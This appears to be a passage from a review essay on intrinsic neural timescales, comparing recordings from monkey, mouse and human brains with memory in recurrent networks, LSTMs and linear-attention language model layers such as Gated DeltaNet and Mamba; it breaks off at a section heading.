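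Only 52 of the 328 neurons had a usable individual timescale. The slower 26 distinguished the two choices better than the faster 26, but the correlation between timescale and coding strength was just 0.30, so timescale accounted for about 9% of the variation. The timescale for the whole population was 131 ms. A trace decaying at that rate would shrink to about 5% in 400 ms, so the population is unlikely to hold a choice through passive decay. A long timescale may instead reflect strong connections among neurons, which can sustain a signal when the task requires it.

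Some task-related signals last far longer. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* describes neurons in monkeys' frontal cortex whose firing still reflected rewards from up to ten trials earlier. Areas with longer intrinsic timescales tend to keep traces of reward for longer. However, in *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention*, Zeraati, Shi and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that, among individual neurons within an area, intrinsic timescale is unrelated to how long task-related signals last.

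The same neurons can also change their timescale from one trial to the next. Zeraati and colleagues recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual hierarchy, while monkeys watched for a small change in one of several patterns. They found a fast timescale of about 5 ms and a slow one. When the monkeys attended to the part of the scene that the neurons covered, the slow timescale rose from 115 to 141 ms on average, while the fast one stayed the same. The slow timescale was correlated with the monkeys' reaction times. Fitting curves directly to short recordings gives biased estimates, so the researchers instead simulated spikes with known timescales and looked for the simulations that best matched the data.

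Of the network models they compared, the best explanation was a slight increase in how effectively neurons excited one another. A simple case shows why a slight increase is enough. Suppose a unit with a built-in time constant of 5 ms feeds its own activity back with strength w. Its activity then lasts

τ = 5 / (1 − w) milliseconds

Raising the connection strength w from 0.957 to 0.965 is enough to lengthen τ from 115 to 141 ms. When w is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects on how long activity persists.

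Longer timescales do not always come with much better processing. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* (Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues, 2026) reports two groups of neurons in the frontal eye field, a brain area that helps direct gaze and attention. Their average timescales were 27 and 103 ms. The slow group was slightly better at signalling, over several hundred milliseconds, whether an object that stood out from its surroundings was in the area the neurons covered. The slow group scored 0.76 and the fast group 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance.

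Soyuhos and colleagues then temporarily silenced part of the parietal cortex by cooling it. Timescales in the frontal eye field became longer, especially in the fast group, but the neurons' response to standout objects got worse, especially in the slow group. The experiment provides rare causal evidence that a neuron's timescale depends partly on input from a distant area. It also shows that lengthening the timescale does not by itself improve what the neurons represent.

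### The whole mouse brain

Shi, Zeraati and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, found that the evolutionarily older parts of the brain beneath the cortex have slow timescales. These regions might be expected to be fast if timescales simply rose from sensory areas to frontal cortex. The study used recordings from 223 brain regions in 115 mice, made during ten minutes of rest after a task. The researchers fitted a sum of up to four exponentials to each neuron's autocorrelation, then summarised the neuron by a weighted average of its timescales. The fit was good for 11,468 of 27,960 neurons, and half of these needed two timescales.

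The median timescale in the midbrain and hindbrain was about five times that in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. Some areas of the cortex had medians of tens of milliseconds, while many areas of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum had medians of several seconds. Shi and colleagues suggest that the slow regions need to combine information over long periods because they help control breathing, digestion and movement. Controlling these functions does not require remembering anything like an instruction.

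*A Brain-Wide Atlas of Intrinsic Neural Timescales in Mice* (2026) applies a different estimator to a larger release of the same dataset. It gives median timescales of 213 ms for the forebrain, 765 ms for the midbrain and 956 ms for the hindbrain. But the mice had just finished their task, and leftover activity may have lengthened some of the estimates. Only 15% of the recorded units passed the quality checks.

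Shi and colleagues did find a rise in timescale across the cortex, but it was modest. The correlation between an area's timescale and its anatomical rank was 0.41 in the cortex and not significant in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Across individual neurons, region explained only 2.5% of the variation in timescale, while local patterns of gene activity explained 14%.

What the regions had in common was the distribution of their slow timescales. Above a cutoff that was usually near the median, the density of neurons with timescale τ followed a power law:

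p(τ) ∝ τ^(−2)

With this exponent, a tenfold increase in τ leaves a tenth as many neurons above it. A log-normal distribution fitted about as well, so the power law is not certain. Shi and colleagues show how one could arise in a linear network. Each pattern of activity decays at some rate s and has a timescale of 1/s. If f(s) is the density of decay rates, the density of timescales is

p(τ) = f(1/τ) / τ²

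In a network at the edge of instability, the slowest patterns of activity barely decay. If the decay rates are spread evenly near zero, the timescales follow a power-law distribution with an exponent of 2. This explanation requires finely tuned connection strengths. Nonlinear networks with a few very strong connections can produce the same distribution without such tuning, and the recordings are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

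As the last section showed, a mixture of exponentials with widely spread time constants can imitate a power law, and the mouse brain appears to contain such a mixture. If neurons' timescales followed a power-law distribution with an exponent of 2, and every neuron were weighted equally, the population's average autocorrelation would fall as 1/t at long lags.

### Larger assemblies and larger brains

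Size could affect persistence through the number of neurons that work together, or through the size of the whole brain. Stern, Istrate and Mazzucato (2023), in *A reservoir of timescales emerges in recurrent circuits with heterogeneous neural assemblies*, studied the first possibility in theory and simulation. An assembly is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another. In their simpler model, each assembly is a single unit with activity x, which changes as

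dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x) + input from other assemblies

Here w is the assembly's size multiplied by the average strength of its internal connections. If w is well above 1, the assembly has two stable levels of activity, and fluctuations from the rest of the network occasionally push it from one to the other. For large w, the average time T between switches follows

log T ≈ k (w² − w log w)

where k depends on the strength and speed of the fluctuations. If k were 1, raising w from 3 to 4 would make T about 116 times as long. In a more realistic simulation of 10,000 spiking neurons, the average time that an assembly stayed active ranged from 20 ms to 100 seconds, which was as long as the simulation ran.

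Activity can therefore last much longer in a larger assembly, but also in a small one with stronger internal connections. When Stern and colleagues replaced the input an assembly receives from the rest of the network with rapid random noise, strengthening the assembly's internal connections no longer lengthened its timescale. Giving half the units a longer built-in time constant slowed the whole network, but the two halves still had nearly the same timescale.

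Stern and colleagues chose a spread of w that reproduced the distribution of timescales in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. This is weak evidence that an assembly's size is directly linked to its timescale, because the spread was chosen to fit and nobody had measured the assemblies involved. Stern and colleagues describe the link as a prediction for future experiments.

Few studies have used the same method on species with different brain sizes. *Consistent hierarchies of single-neuron timescales in mice, macaques and humans* (Zeisler, Love and colleagues, 2024) estimated the timescales of 17,458 neurons in five brain areas from the intervals between their spikes. In all three species, timescales were longest in the anterior cingulate cortex and shortest in the hippocampus. Humans had the longest timescales of the three species in the orbitofrontal cortex but the shortest in the amygdala,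 which suggests that a larger brain does not slow activity everywhere. Three species are too few to establish how timescales change with brain size, and these three also differ in many other ways.

Even a very small brain can sustain activity for tens of seconds. In larval zebrafish, which have only about 100,000 neurons, some cells that help hold the eyes in position keep firing with decay times of 0.5 to 50 seconds. The corresponding cells in primates have a similarly wide range of decay times. These figures describe a specialised circuit in use rather than activity at rest, so they aren't directly comparable with the cortical timescales.

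### Goals that last for days

People can keep a goal for days, far longer than any of these timescales. A trace with the longest time constant in Murray's table, 340 ms, would shrink to about 10^−77 of its original strength after a minute. Even with the 50-second time constant of the slowest zebrafish cells, less than 10^−31 would remain after an hour. Activity that switches between stable levels need not fade this way, and ten-minute recordings cannot rule out signals that last for hours. But people also keep goals through sleep, when activity changes throughout the brain.

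Lasting changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons, must therefore store much of what a person intends to do. Something then has to reactivate the goal when it becomes relevant, and people often rely on notes and calendars to make sure this happens. Long-term storage depends little on slow activity. For example, people need the hippocampus to form lasting memories of events, yet it had the shortest timescales in all three species that Zeisler and colleagues compared.

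A transformer's attention is more like reactivation than persistent activity, because it retrieves an old instruction from an exact copy. An agent's instruction file works like a written note. The recordings are most relevant to the recurrent state of a hybrid model, where information must persist from one step to the next.

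## Experiments on small networks that learn their own timescales

A neuron's own properties and its connections both affect how long its activity lasts. Researchers recording from a brain can rarely change one without changing the other, but in a small artificial network they can set both. They can also vary the network's size or training method and measure how its memory changes.

Many of these experiments use leaky units. At each time step of length Δt, unit i updates its activity h_i by the rule

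h_i(t) = (1 − α_i) h_i(t−1) + α_i φ(input_i(t) + Σ_j W_ij h_j(t−1) + b_i),  where α_i = 1 − e^(−Δt/τ_i)

Here τ_i is the unit's intrinsic timescale, W_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, b_i is a constant, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. If a unit receives nothing, its activity shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δt/τ_i) at every step. After 2,400 ms, about 2% of the activity is left with a timescale of 640 ms, and less than a millionth with a timescale of 160 ms.

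In *Intrinsic Timescale Placement Shapes Temporal Computation and Learning in Recurrent Networks*, Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis (2026) built networks of 128 leaky units with time constants from 40 to 640 ms. These networks still carried usable information about a stimulus after 2,400 ms. A readout could in principle amplify the remaining 2% of the signal, but it would also amplify newer noise.

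Connections are a better explanation. If a group of units with a time constant of 640 ms feeds 90% of its activity back to itself, its effective timescale is 640/(1 − 0.9), or 6,400 ms, and about 69% of the signal remains after 2,400 ms. A network can therefore get a long memory from slow units, from connections that keep activity going, or from both.

### Mixed time constants

Abulikemu and colleagues first tested whether a network benefits from having units with different time constants. They trained networks of 64 units in which either all units shared one learned time constant or each unit learned its own. The main task was to separate two hidden signals from a noisy mixture when one signal changed 16 times as fast as the other. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is the best possible result using only the current input and 1 is the best possible result using the whole past.

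| Connections between units | Score with a shared time constant | Advantage of mixed time constants | Typical spread of effective timescales with a shared time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.257 | factor of 1.05 |
| Random and fixed | 0.934 | 0.029 | factor of 1.3 |
| Trained | 0.994 | 0.002 | factor of 2.9 |

(The last column comes from a second task, in which the networks had to repeat inputs from 4, 8 and 16 steps earlier. The advantage of mixed time constants shrank in the same way there.)

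Without connections, units that share a time constant all forget at the same rate, so adding more of them improves memory little. In a version of the second task with a single delay of eight steps, Abulikemu and colleagues measured how well the units' decay curves could together represent an input from eight steps back. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with a shared time constant scored 0.043. The formula for a single linear unit gives a capacity at that lag of (1 − λ²)λ^16, which has a maximum of 0.043, so training had evidently found the best single time constant. Further improvement required mixed time constants, which raised the score to 0.214.

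When training could adjust the connections, units with identical time constants developed varied effective timescales, which typically differed from the average by a factor of 2.9. Mixing the time constants then gave almost no further advantage. The tasks were simple and the delays short, so mixing might help more with harder tasks or longer delays.

### Which units are slow

Even when a network has a fixed set of time constants, it matters which units get the long ones. As the theory of linear networks shows, some patterns of activity decay more slowly than others. Abulikemu and colleagues call these patterns slow modes. They gave every unit the same time constant, worked out the modes of that network, and scored each unit by

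s_i = Σ_k q_k |v_ik|²

where v_ik is the unit's part in mode k and q_k is larger for modes that decay more slowly. They then dealt out the real time constants. In the aligned arrangement, the units with the highest scores got the longest time constants, and in the anti-aligned arrangement they got the shortest. The connections and the set of time constants stayed the same.

Giving the longer time constants to the units with stronger feedback could widen a network's range of timescales. Suppose one group of units feeds back 90% of its activity and a separate group feeds back 10%. If the first group has a time constant of 640 ms and the second 40 ms, their effective timescales are 6,400 and 44 ms. Swapping the time constants changes these to 400 and 711 ms, so the network loses both its long memory and its quick response.

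The simulated networks behaved similarly. Alignment broadened the spread of effective timescales about equally in networks with purely random connections and in those with a few highly connected hubs. Giving the long time constants to the units with the most connections had a smaller effect, especially in the random networks, where a unit's number of connections is a weaker predictor of its part in the slow modes.

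Abulikemu and colleagues tested whether alignment also improved memory by keeping the connections fixed and training only a readout on four tasks. Two required the network to remember a direction and later point the same way or the opposite way. The other two required it to hold a decision based on noisy evidence or compare the categories of two stimuli. With a delay of 2,400 ms, the aligned arrangement did better on all four tasks in all three types of network. The benefit was small at short delays, generally peaked at 1,600 to 2,000 ms, and then shrank as the tasks became too hard for either arrangement. On the decision task at 1,600 ms, alignment reduced the error rate by 8.3 percentage points.

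Two further tests support the explanation. Among arrangements with nearly the same average effective timescale, those with a wider spread of timescales had an error rate 7.5 percentage points lower on the decision task at 1,600 ms. Disrupting the slow modes during the delay removed more of the benefit of alignment than disrupting fast modes that carried a similar amount of activity.

When training could also change the connections, aligning the time constants with the slow modes still gave networks a head start on the direction task. The extra reduction in error early in training grew from 0.023 at 400 ms to 0.158 at 2,400 ms. Networks that began with a poor arrangement partly caught up by rebuilding their slow modes around the units with long time constants. In a separate test, letting training change the time constants reduced error by 0.137 when the connections were fixed but by only 0.001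 when they were trainable. The learned time constants did not line up with the slow modes in either case, so training does not reliably produce the arrangement that works best when researchers impose it.

### The comparison with human brain wiring

Abulikemu and colleagues also looked for the aligned arrangement in people. They used a map of the connections among 400 regions of the human cortex, averaged over 327 people, to compute how much each region contributes to the slow modes. They then compared these contributions with the regions' activity timescales, measured in 33 people by magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Regions with longer timescales tended to contribute more, with a correlation of 0.565. The correlation was only just significant (p = 0.048) in a test that rotates the map of timescales over the surface of the brain to account for similarity between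 neighbouring regions.

They then assigned time constants in a model with the same wiring according to the measured order of the regions. This order produced a wider spread of effective timescales than 97.6% of the rotated maps did.

However, the recordings give effective timescales, which include the influence of connections. A model in which every region had the same time constant produced effective timescales that correlated with the recordings at 0.523, almost as high as the original correlation, although this result was not quite statistically significant. Wiring alone could therefore account for much of the match. To show that the cortex places its slow neurons on slow modes, researchers would need to measure the neurons' own time constants.

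### How the curriculum decides where memory sits

In the networks described so far, researchers chose where the memory could come from. In *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum and affect performance*, Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) let training adjust both the time constants and the connections. They found that whether the networks relied on time constants or connections for memory depended on the order of the training tasks.

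Khajehabdollahi and colleagues trained networks of 500 leaky units on streams of zeros and ones. In the parity task, the network had to output at every step whether the last N digits contained an odd number of ones. In the matching task, it had to output whether the current digit was the same as the one N − 1 steps earlier. Training directly on either task was difficult for N above about 10, so they started with N = 2 and raised N by one each time a network reached 98% accuracy.

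The experiments used two curricula. In the single-task curriculum, a network trained only on the current N. In the cumulative curriculum, a network got a new output for each N and had to keep answering correctly for all the earlier ones.

| | Single-task curriculum | Cumulative curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest N reliably reached, parity | about 35 | about 100 |
| Largest N reliably reached, matching | about 90 | about 100 |
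| Average time constant as N grows | rises | falls towards 1 step |
| Most damaging units to remove | those with long time constants | those with short time constants |

(Training stopped at N = 101, so the cumulative networks might have gone further.)

A unit with a time constant of one step has no memory of its own, because in this model its activity depends only on what it has just received. The networks that remembered longest therefore held nearly all their memory in the connections. When Khajehabdollahi and colleagues fixed every time constant at 1, the cumulative networks learned just as well, but fixing them at 2 or more made learning much worse. One likely reason is that a slow unit blends successive digits, and parity depends on every digit separately. When each digit lasted for several steps, the time constants settled near that number instead.

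Under the single-task curriculum, networks forgot how to handle smaller values of N, and retraining the output did not restore the ability. They were also more sensitive to random changes in their connections. All the networks had the same number of units, so the rise from about 35 digits to about 100 came from training alone. The cumulative curriculum also sped up learning in LSTMs and gated recurrent units, a simpler gated design.

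*Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) had already described difficulty with direct training. Its networks had to remember an image and later report its class. When trained on the full task from the start, they ended up reporting nothing, but they could learn versions with short delays or only a few classes.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects the kind of memory a network develops. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks on tasks with a delay. In simple versions of the task, some networks got through the delay by entering a region where activity barely changed, while others learned a cycle that brought them to the right response at the right time. High learning rates, longer delays and a short waiting period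 after the response all favoured cycles. Both solutions can look identical during a trial, but a network with a cycle repeats its response after the trial ends, so a memory test that stops at the length used in training can miss such differences.

### Fast and slow units in one network

*Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity* (Kurikawa, 2025) used a task closer to following an instruction. A cue at the start of each trial set one of two contexts, and two stimuli followed. If the stimuli matched, the context determined which of two outputs the network had to respond on, so it had to remember the cue throughout the trial.

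The networks had 200 units, of which 80% had a time constant of 1 and the rest were slower. Training worked best when the slow units had a time constant of about 10. When every unit had a time constant of 1, no network learned the task. But Kurikawa did not report networks in which every unit had a time constant of 10, so the benefit could come from the slow units themselves rather than from the mixture.

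The fast units distinguished the two contexts more strongly, but silencing ten slow units did more damage than silencing ten fast ones. Kurikawa concludes that fast units encode the signals and slow units sustain them. The comparison was uneven, though, because ten units were a quarter of the slow group and only a sixteenth of the fast group, which had many more units left to compensate.

Connections also narrowed the difference between the groups. The slow units' built-in time constant was ten times as long as the fast units', but their activity lasted only about 1.7 times as long (38 against 23). In another comparison, raising the slow time constant from 5 to 20 only doubled the measured timescale, from 33 to 66.

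Khajehabdollahi and colleagues showed that networks with only fast units can learn long memories, but they trained these networks with the help of a curriculum. Slow units may matter most when training would otherwise fail to build memory into the connections. The two tasks are too different to test this directly.

### Adding more units

An early experiment suggests that adding units to a network improves its performance only up to a point. In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) trained networks to reproduce a pulse after a delay. The time constant equaled the 1 ms time step, so all memory had to come from the connections. With 50 units, performance worsened as the delay grew and reached its lowest level at about 120 ms. They then fixed the delay at 150 ms and added units. Performance improved up to about 200 units, and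 larger networks did no better.

This result covers only one simple task, one delay and one plain type of network. A longer delay might have moved the plateau. The limit may also have come from training rather than a lack of capacity, because the network had to time its response as well as remember the pulse. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that delaying an output is hard to learn in itself, and that networks had little or no trouble with a version of their task without the delay. In their simplest mathematical model, the highest learning rate that still works falls as T^(−β) for a delay of length T, with β between 4 and 5, so doubling the delay makes that rate 16 to 32 times smaller. Adding units may not remove such a limit.

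Abulikemu and colleagues later tested networks with fixed connections. Networks of 64 units performed close to chance after 2,400 ms under both arrangements, so the researchers compared sizes at 1,600 ms. At 1,600 ms, alignment helped networks of 64, 128 and 256 units on all four tasks. Size evidently matters when a network can't train its connections, but larger networks still need their slow units in the right place.

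A network's structure can also make up for a small number of parameters. Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, trained networks to classify sequences of 81 symbols in which "letters" formed "words" and words formed "sentences". A recurrent network with tightly restricted connections and time constants spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale learned faster than a generic one, with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. It also handled sequences at speeds that were not in its training data.

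In a related network without recurrent connections, the integration window grew exponentially from layer to layer, even though every layer had the same set of time constants. Sarkar and Howard measured the window by scrambling the input at different scales, much as Lerner and colleagues had scrambled stories for people in a scanner. The window grew because each layer combined patterns that the layer below had already assembled. A higher area can therefore have a long integration window without having slower units.

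### Timescales in early language models

LSTMs trained on ordinary text made little use of long timescales. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They fed it the second half of a long sentence from *Anna Karenina*, preceded by either the real first half or an unrelated passage. Because the later words were identical, any difference in a unit's activity came from the earlier context. They counted how many words it took for this difference to halve.

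In the second layer, which retained context for longer than the first, about 70% of the units had timescales shorter than three words, and only about 13% had timescales longer than seven. An LSTM with 100 units per layer and a model with gated recurrent units also had few slow units. Some slow units in the original model had strong connections to many others. Removing nine of these units worsened predictions throughout the sentence, while removing ten other slow units worsened only predictions of the last words.

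When a full stop separated the two passages, most units lost nearly all trace of the earlier one. The Wikipedia test set that accompanied the model consisted of unrelated sentences. If the training text had the same form, retaining information past a full stop would not have improved the model's performance in training.

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, found a similar bias towards short timescales in another LSTM, where over 90% of units had a time constant below ten words. They also showed how to correct it, by choosing time constants whose exponentials combine into a power law with exponent d. If the units' time constants T follow the distribution

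P(T) = T^(−d−1) e^(−1/T) / Γ(d)

then their average trace after t words is exactly (1 + t)^(−d). An LSTM trained on English approximated a distribution of this form. When Mahto and colleagues trained the same model on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before, nearly all its time constants were short and similar, so the training text had shaped them.

They then fixed the forget-gate biases in the second layer to give the desired distribution, with most time constants below 20 words and a few in the thousands. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, fell from 61.4 to 59.7 on one collection of text and from 69.9 to 68.1 on another. It fell by 7% for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the first collection's training text, but hardly changed for the most common words. Removing units with time constants of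 20 to 300 words harmed predictions of rare words the most. These words often depend on the topic of a passage rather than on the last few words.

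## Experiments on how much language model architectures can store and recall

The LSTMs in the last section kept their memory in a few hundred units per layer. The recurrent layers of current language models use a matrix instead, which can hold more than 100,000 numbers per layer. The alternatives to these layers are full attention and hybrids that combine attention with recurrence.

The matrix comes from a small change to the attention formula. Suppose a layer drops the exponential and weights each old value by the plain product of query and key. As Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set out, the layer can then regroup the sum:

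Σ_i (q_t · k_i) v_i = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The bracketed sum does not involve the query, so the layer can add each token's v_i k_iᵀ to a running matrix S and discard the token. Its memory and work per token stay constant however long the text gets. The disadvantage is interference, because a query to S picks up a little of every value whose key overlaps with the query. In standard attention, the exponential lets one close match outweigh thousands of poor ones.

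Mamba-2 and gated linear attention multiply the state matrix S by a decay gate at each step, which clears out old content. DeltaNet corrects stored values instead of just adding to them, and Gated DeltaNet does both.

Some designs fall between a fixed state and full attention. He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, combined recurrent layers with attention layers that keep only some of the old keys and values. A small network scores each token, and the layer drops low-scoring tokens once they leave a window of recent text. On retrieval tests, models with 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters performed nearly as well as full transformers. However, later queries cannot reach a dropped token, so these attention layers would keep an old instruction only if the small network had scored it as important soon after it arrived.

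### One update of Gated DeltaNet

In the notation of the earlier sections, Gated DeltaNet processes a token in three steps:

1. Decay the state: S′ = α_t S_{t−1}
2. Look up what the state now returns for the token's key: p_t = S′ k_t
3. Write a correction: S_t = S′ + β_t (v_t − p_t) k_tᵀ

The model computes both gates, α_t and β_t, from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1.

Real values are vectors, but this example uses a single number for simplicity. Suppose the state returns 100 for a key that stands for a spending limit, and the text now gives a limit of 50. With α = 0.99, decay reduces the stored 100 to 99, which is 49 more than the new value. With β = 0.9, the layer subtracts 90% of that difference, or 44.1, so the same key now returns 54.9. Plain linear attention would have added the two values and returned 150.

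The update affects other memories too. If a key has nothing in common with the new one, its stored value only shrinks by 1%. If a key of the same length overlaps with the new key by half, its stored value also moves by half the correction, or about −22. Text on a related subject can therefore damage a stored instruction more than the same amount of unrelated filler.

The decay gate in Gated DeltaNet applies to a whole matrix, so clearing stale content also weakens everything else in that matrix. Kimi Delta Attention, a later design, has a separate gate for each channel (each dimension of the keys), so it can in principle keep some channels intact while clearing others.

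### The half-lives that training produces

Because the gates depend on the text, measuring how long a layer retains information requires multiplying its gate values together over real text. Wang (2026) did this in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* for a model with one recurrent layer and 130 million parameters. Its memory had 15 heads of identical design, each with its own matrix. After training, a trace fell to 1/e of its original strength in 1 to 3 tokens in six heads and in 5 to 322 tokens in the other nine. (Wang calls these figures half-lives, but the slowest head's actual half-life is about 223 tokens.) After 2,048 tokens, the length of the training sequences, even the slowest head would retain only about 0.2% of a trace.

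The model also had a state vector that it rewrote at every token. Vectors 1,500 tokens apart still had a similarity of about 0.65, but this came from a constant component that carried no information about the text. When Wang subtracted each sequence's average vector, the similarity fell from 0.31 at a lag of one token to about zero by 256. Wang trained only one model of this kind and did not test whether its predictions depended on the slow heads.

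Starting values may have a lasting influence on how fast each head forgets. In Gated DeltaNet, the decay gate is

α_t = exp(−a · softplus(z_t + b))

where z_t depends on the token, a and b are learned, and softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, found that after training, the parameters that set a and b had correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 with their random starting values. All the values could still have shifted together, but training had done little to reorder them.

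Feng and colleagues therefore started the six heads in each layer with time constants of 1, 5, 28, 147, 776 and 4,096 tokens, each about 5.3 times the last, because exponentials with time constants spaced by a constant factor can together approximate the power-law dependence in text. They also made the gates in the middle layers more responsive to the input than those in the early and late layers. Raising b makes a gate more responsive but also speeds up its decay, so they ran a sample of text through the untrained model and adjusted a to compensate.

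The experiments tested this method on five recurrent designs with about 100 million parameters each. On needle tests, where a model has to find a fact planted in 1,000 to 8,000 tokens of other text, average accuracy rose by 5.3 to 16.7 percentage points. For Gated DeltaNet, it rose from 30.4% to 44.4%, but was only 29.1% when the longest time constant was set to 2,048 tokens instead of 4,096. Choosing only one of the two parameters and leaving the other random gave lower accuracy than leaving both random.

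Each result comes from a single trained model, so some of these large swings may be chance. On tasks with real documents, Gated DeltaNet scored 5.4% before the change and 5.2% after it, which is too low to show much about whether the change helped or hurt. *SDG* (2026), a study of another change to the gates, also found that gains in synthetic retrieval did not carry over evenly to understanding long texts.

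Gates can also learn to retain almost everything. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers to copy a sequence of random tokens. Every layer had a state of 131,072 values, and the software froze the state while the layer reproduced the sequence. The table gives the results for 4,096 tokens.

| Layer | Decay gate | Channels with a half-life under one token | Tokens copied correctly |
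|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | none | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | none | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 0% | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention | one per head | 0% | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention | one per channel | 30.7% | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per channel | 43.7% | 1,988 |

The heads of Gated DeltaNet had half-lives of more than a billion tokens. In the two designs with a gate for each channel, many channels erased their contents almost completely at every step, while nearly all the others retained at least 95.8% over 4,096 steps. The erased channels account for most of the shortfall. In Kimi Delta Attention, about 72 of the 128 channels in each head were usable. If capacity is proportional to usable channels, it should copy about 56% as many tokens as DeltaNet, or 2,080, which is close to the 1,988 it copied.

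Switching off decay after training did not recover the lost capacity but reduced Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy from 48.5% to 0.4%, so the layer had come to depend on decay. On ordinary text, however, Kimi Delta Attention performed best of the four recurrent designs that Lindqvist and Orvieto compared. Fast forgetting may help a model predict text even though it wastes capacity in a copying task.

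### State size and parameter count

Lindqvist and Orvieto also measured how many facts a state can hold. Each sequence began with random pairs of symbols. Later it repeated the first symbol of some pairs, and the model had to supply the second. With a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, layers with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 state values all recalled about one pair for every 32 values. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, which suggests interference rather than a hard limit.

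They then held the state size fixed and varied the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million. This had little effect in most configurations, and dividing the state among more heads also had little effect. Increasing the vocabulary to 32,768 symbols raised the requirement to about 36 values per pair.

One layer of their language models has eight heads, each with a 128 by 128 matrix, for a total of 131,072 values. At 36 values per pair, the layer's predicted capacity is about 3,600 pairs. To test this prediction, they trained single layers of that size on sequences of 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. An attention layer of the same width would fill the same amount of memory with the keys and values of only 64 tokens.

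The ratio implies a much lower capacity than the limit from counting bits, since picking one of 4,096 possible partners takes 12 bits, while 32 numbers of 16 bits each contain 512. Even at that ratio, the recurrent models in Zhou's toy experiments had ample room for every pair, but they recalled between one and nine. They had probably not learned to use the memory they had.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, explain where such a ratio comes from. They found that a trained Mamba layer works much like a hash table, which converts each key into a short code and files the value under it. The codes are not quite independent, so looking up one fact also returns noise from all the others. Recall fails if the noise gives some wrong symbol a higher score than the right one. Among V candidates, the largest noise term is about √(2 ln V) times the typical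 one. For a single query and a large number of facts F, this gives

P(correct) ≈ Φ(√(S/F) − √(2 ln V))

where S is the number of state values available for the facts and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For 8,192 symbols, the second term is 4.25, and the formula gives a 50% chance of recall with 18 state values per fact and about 98% with 40. The number of values needed per fact grows with ln V, so increasing the number of symbols to 32,768 should raise a requirement of 32 values to about 37. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured 36 values per fact in other recurrent designs.

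Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified Mamba layer without gates. Full Mamba layers followed the same curve once the researchers adjusted one constant. Extra layers helped as much as a proportionally larger state. The researchers kept the best of several training runs, so the formula describes what a layer can learn, and a typical run may do worse.

Released models with larger states usually also have more parameters, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *StateX*, enlarged the states of two trained models with almost no change in the number of parameters. In the gated linear attention model, they merged the heads within each of four layers into one, then trained the model further. Merging H heads, each with a d_k by d_v state matrix, increases a layer's state from H·d_k·d_v values to H²·d_k·d_v.

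| Model | Parameters | State values | Needle accuracy, up to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention, original state | 1.37 billion | 12.6 million | 26.0% |
| Gated linear attention, larger state | 1.37 billion | 18.9 million | 42.2% |
| Mamba-2, original state | 1.34 billion | 25.0 million | 33.2% |
| Mamba-2, larger state | 1.35 billion | 37.4 million | 39.2% |

The models with the original state had the same amount of further training. Shen and colleagues also reset some of the weights, so state size was not the only difference, but the results agree with those from small networks.

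A short instruction takes up little of a state this large. In the copying experiments, each random token needed about 30 state values, so a 100-token instruction would need about 3,000, or 2% of one layer's state. Later text is more likely than a lack of initial space to degrade an instruction, as the theory suggested.

### States too large to learn forgetting

A larger state can also cause trouble if the training texts are too short for it. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this with Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest could find a five-digit passkey almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was recent.

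Fast decay could not explain this, because a model that forgets quickly should still recall what it has just read. In fact, some heads retained more than 99.7% of the first token's trace after 8,000 tokens, which implies a time constant of over 2.6 million tokens. The state kept accumulating content until the memories interfered with one another. Slightly stronger decay improved predictions on long texts without retraining.

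Chen and colleagues argue that a model learns to forget only if its training texts contain more information than its state can hold. In one training run on 512-token texts, the model could handle longer texts early on but later lost that ability. Across several models, the length of training text needed to learn forgetting rose linearly with state size.

The longest text in which a model could find a passkey hidden among filler grew exponentially with the size of the model's state. After further training on longer texts, a model with 370 million parameters found the passkey with near-perfect accuracy in texts of 256,000 tokens. But the filler was repetitive, so a longer text contained little extra information. An agent's history is much more varied and would fill the state sooner.

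### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

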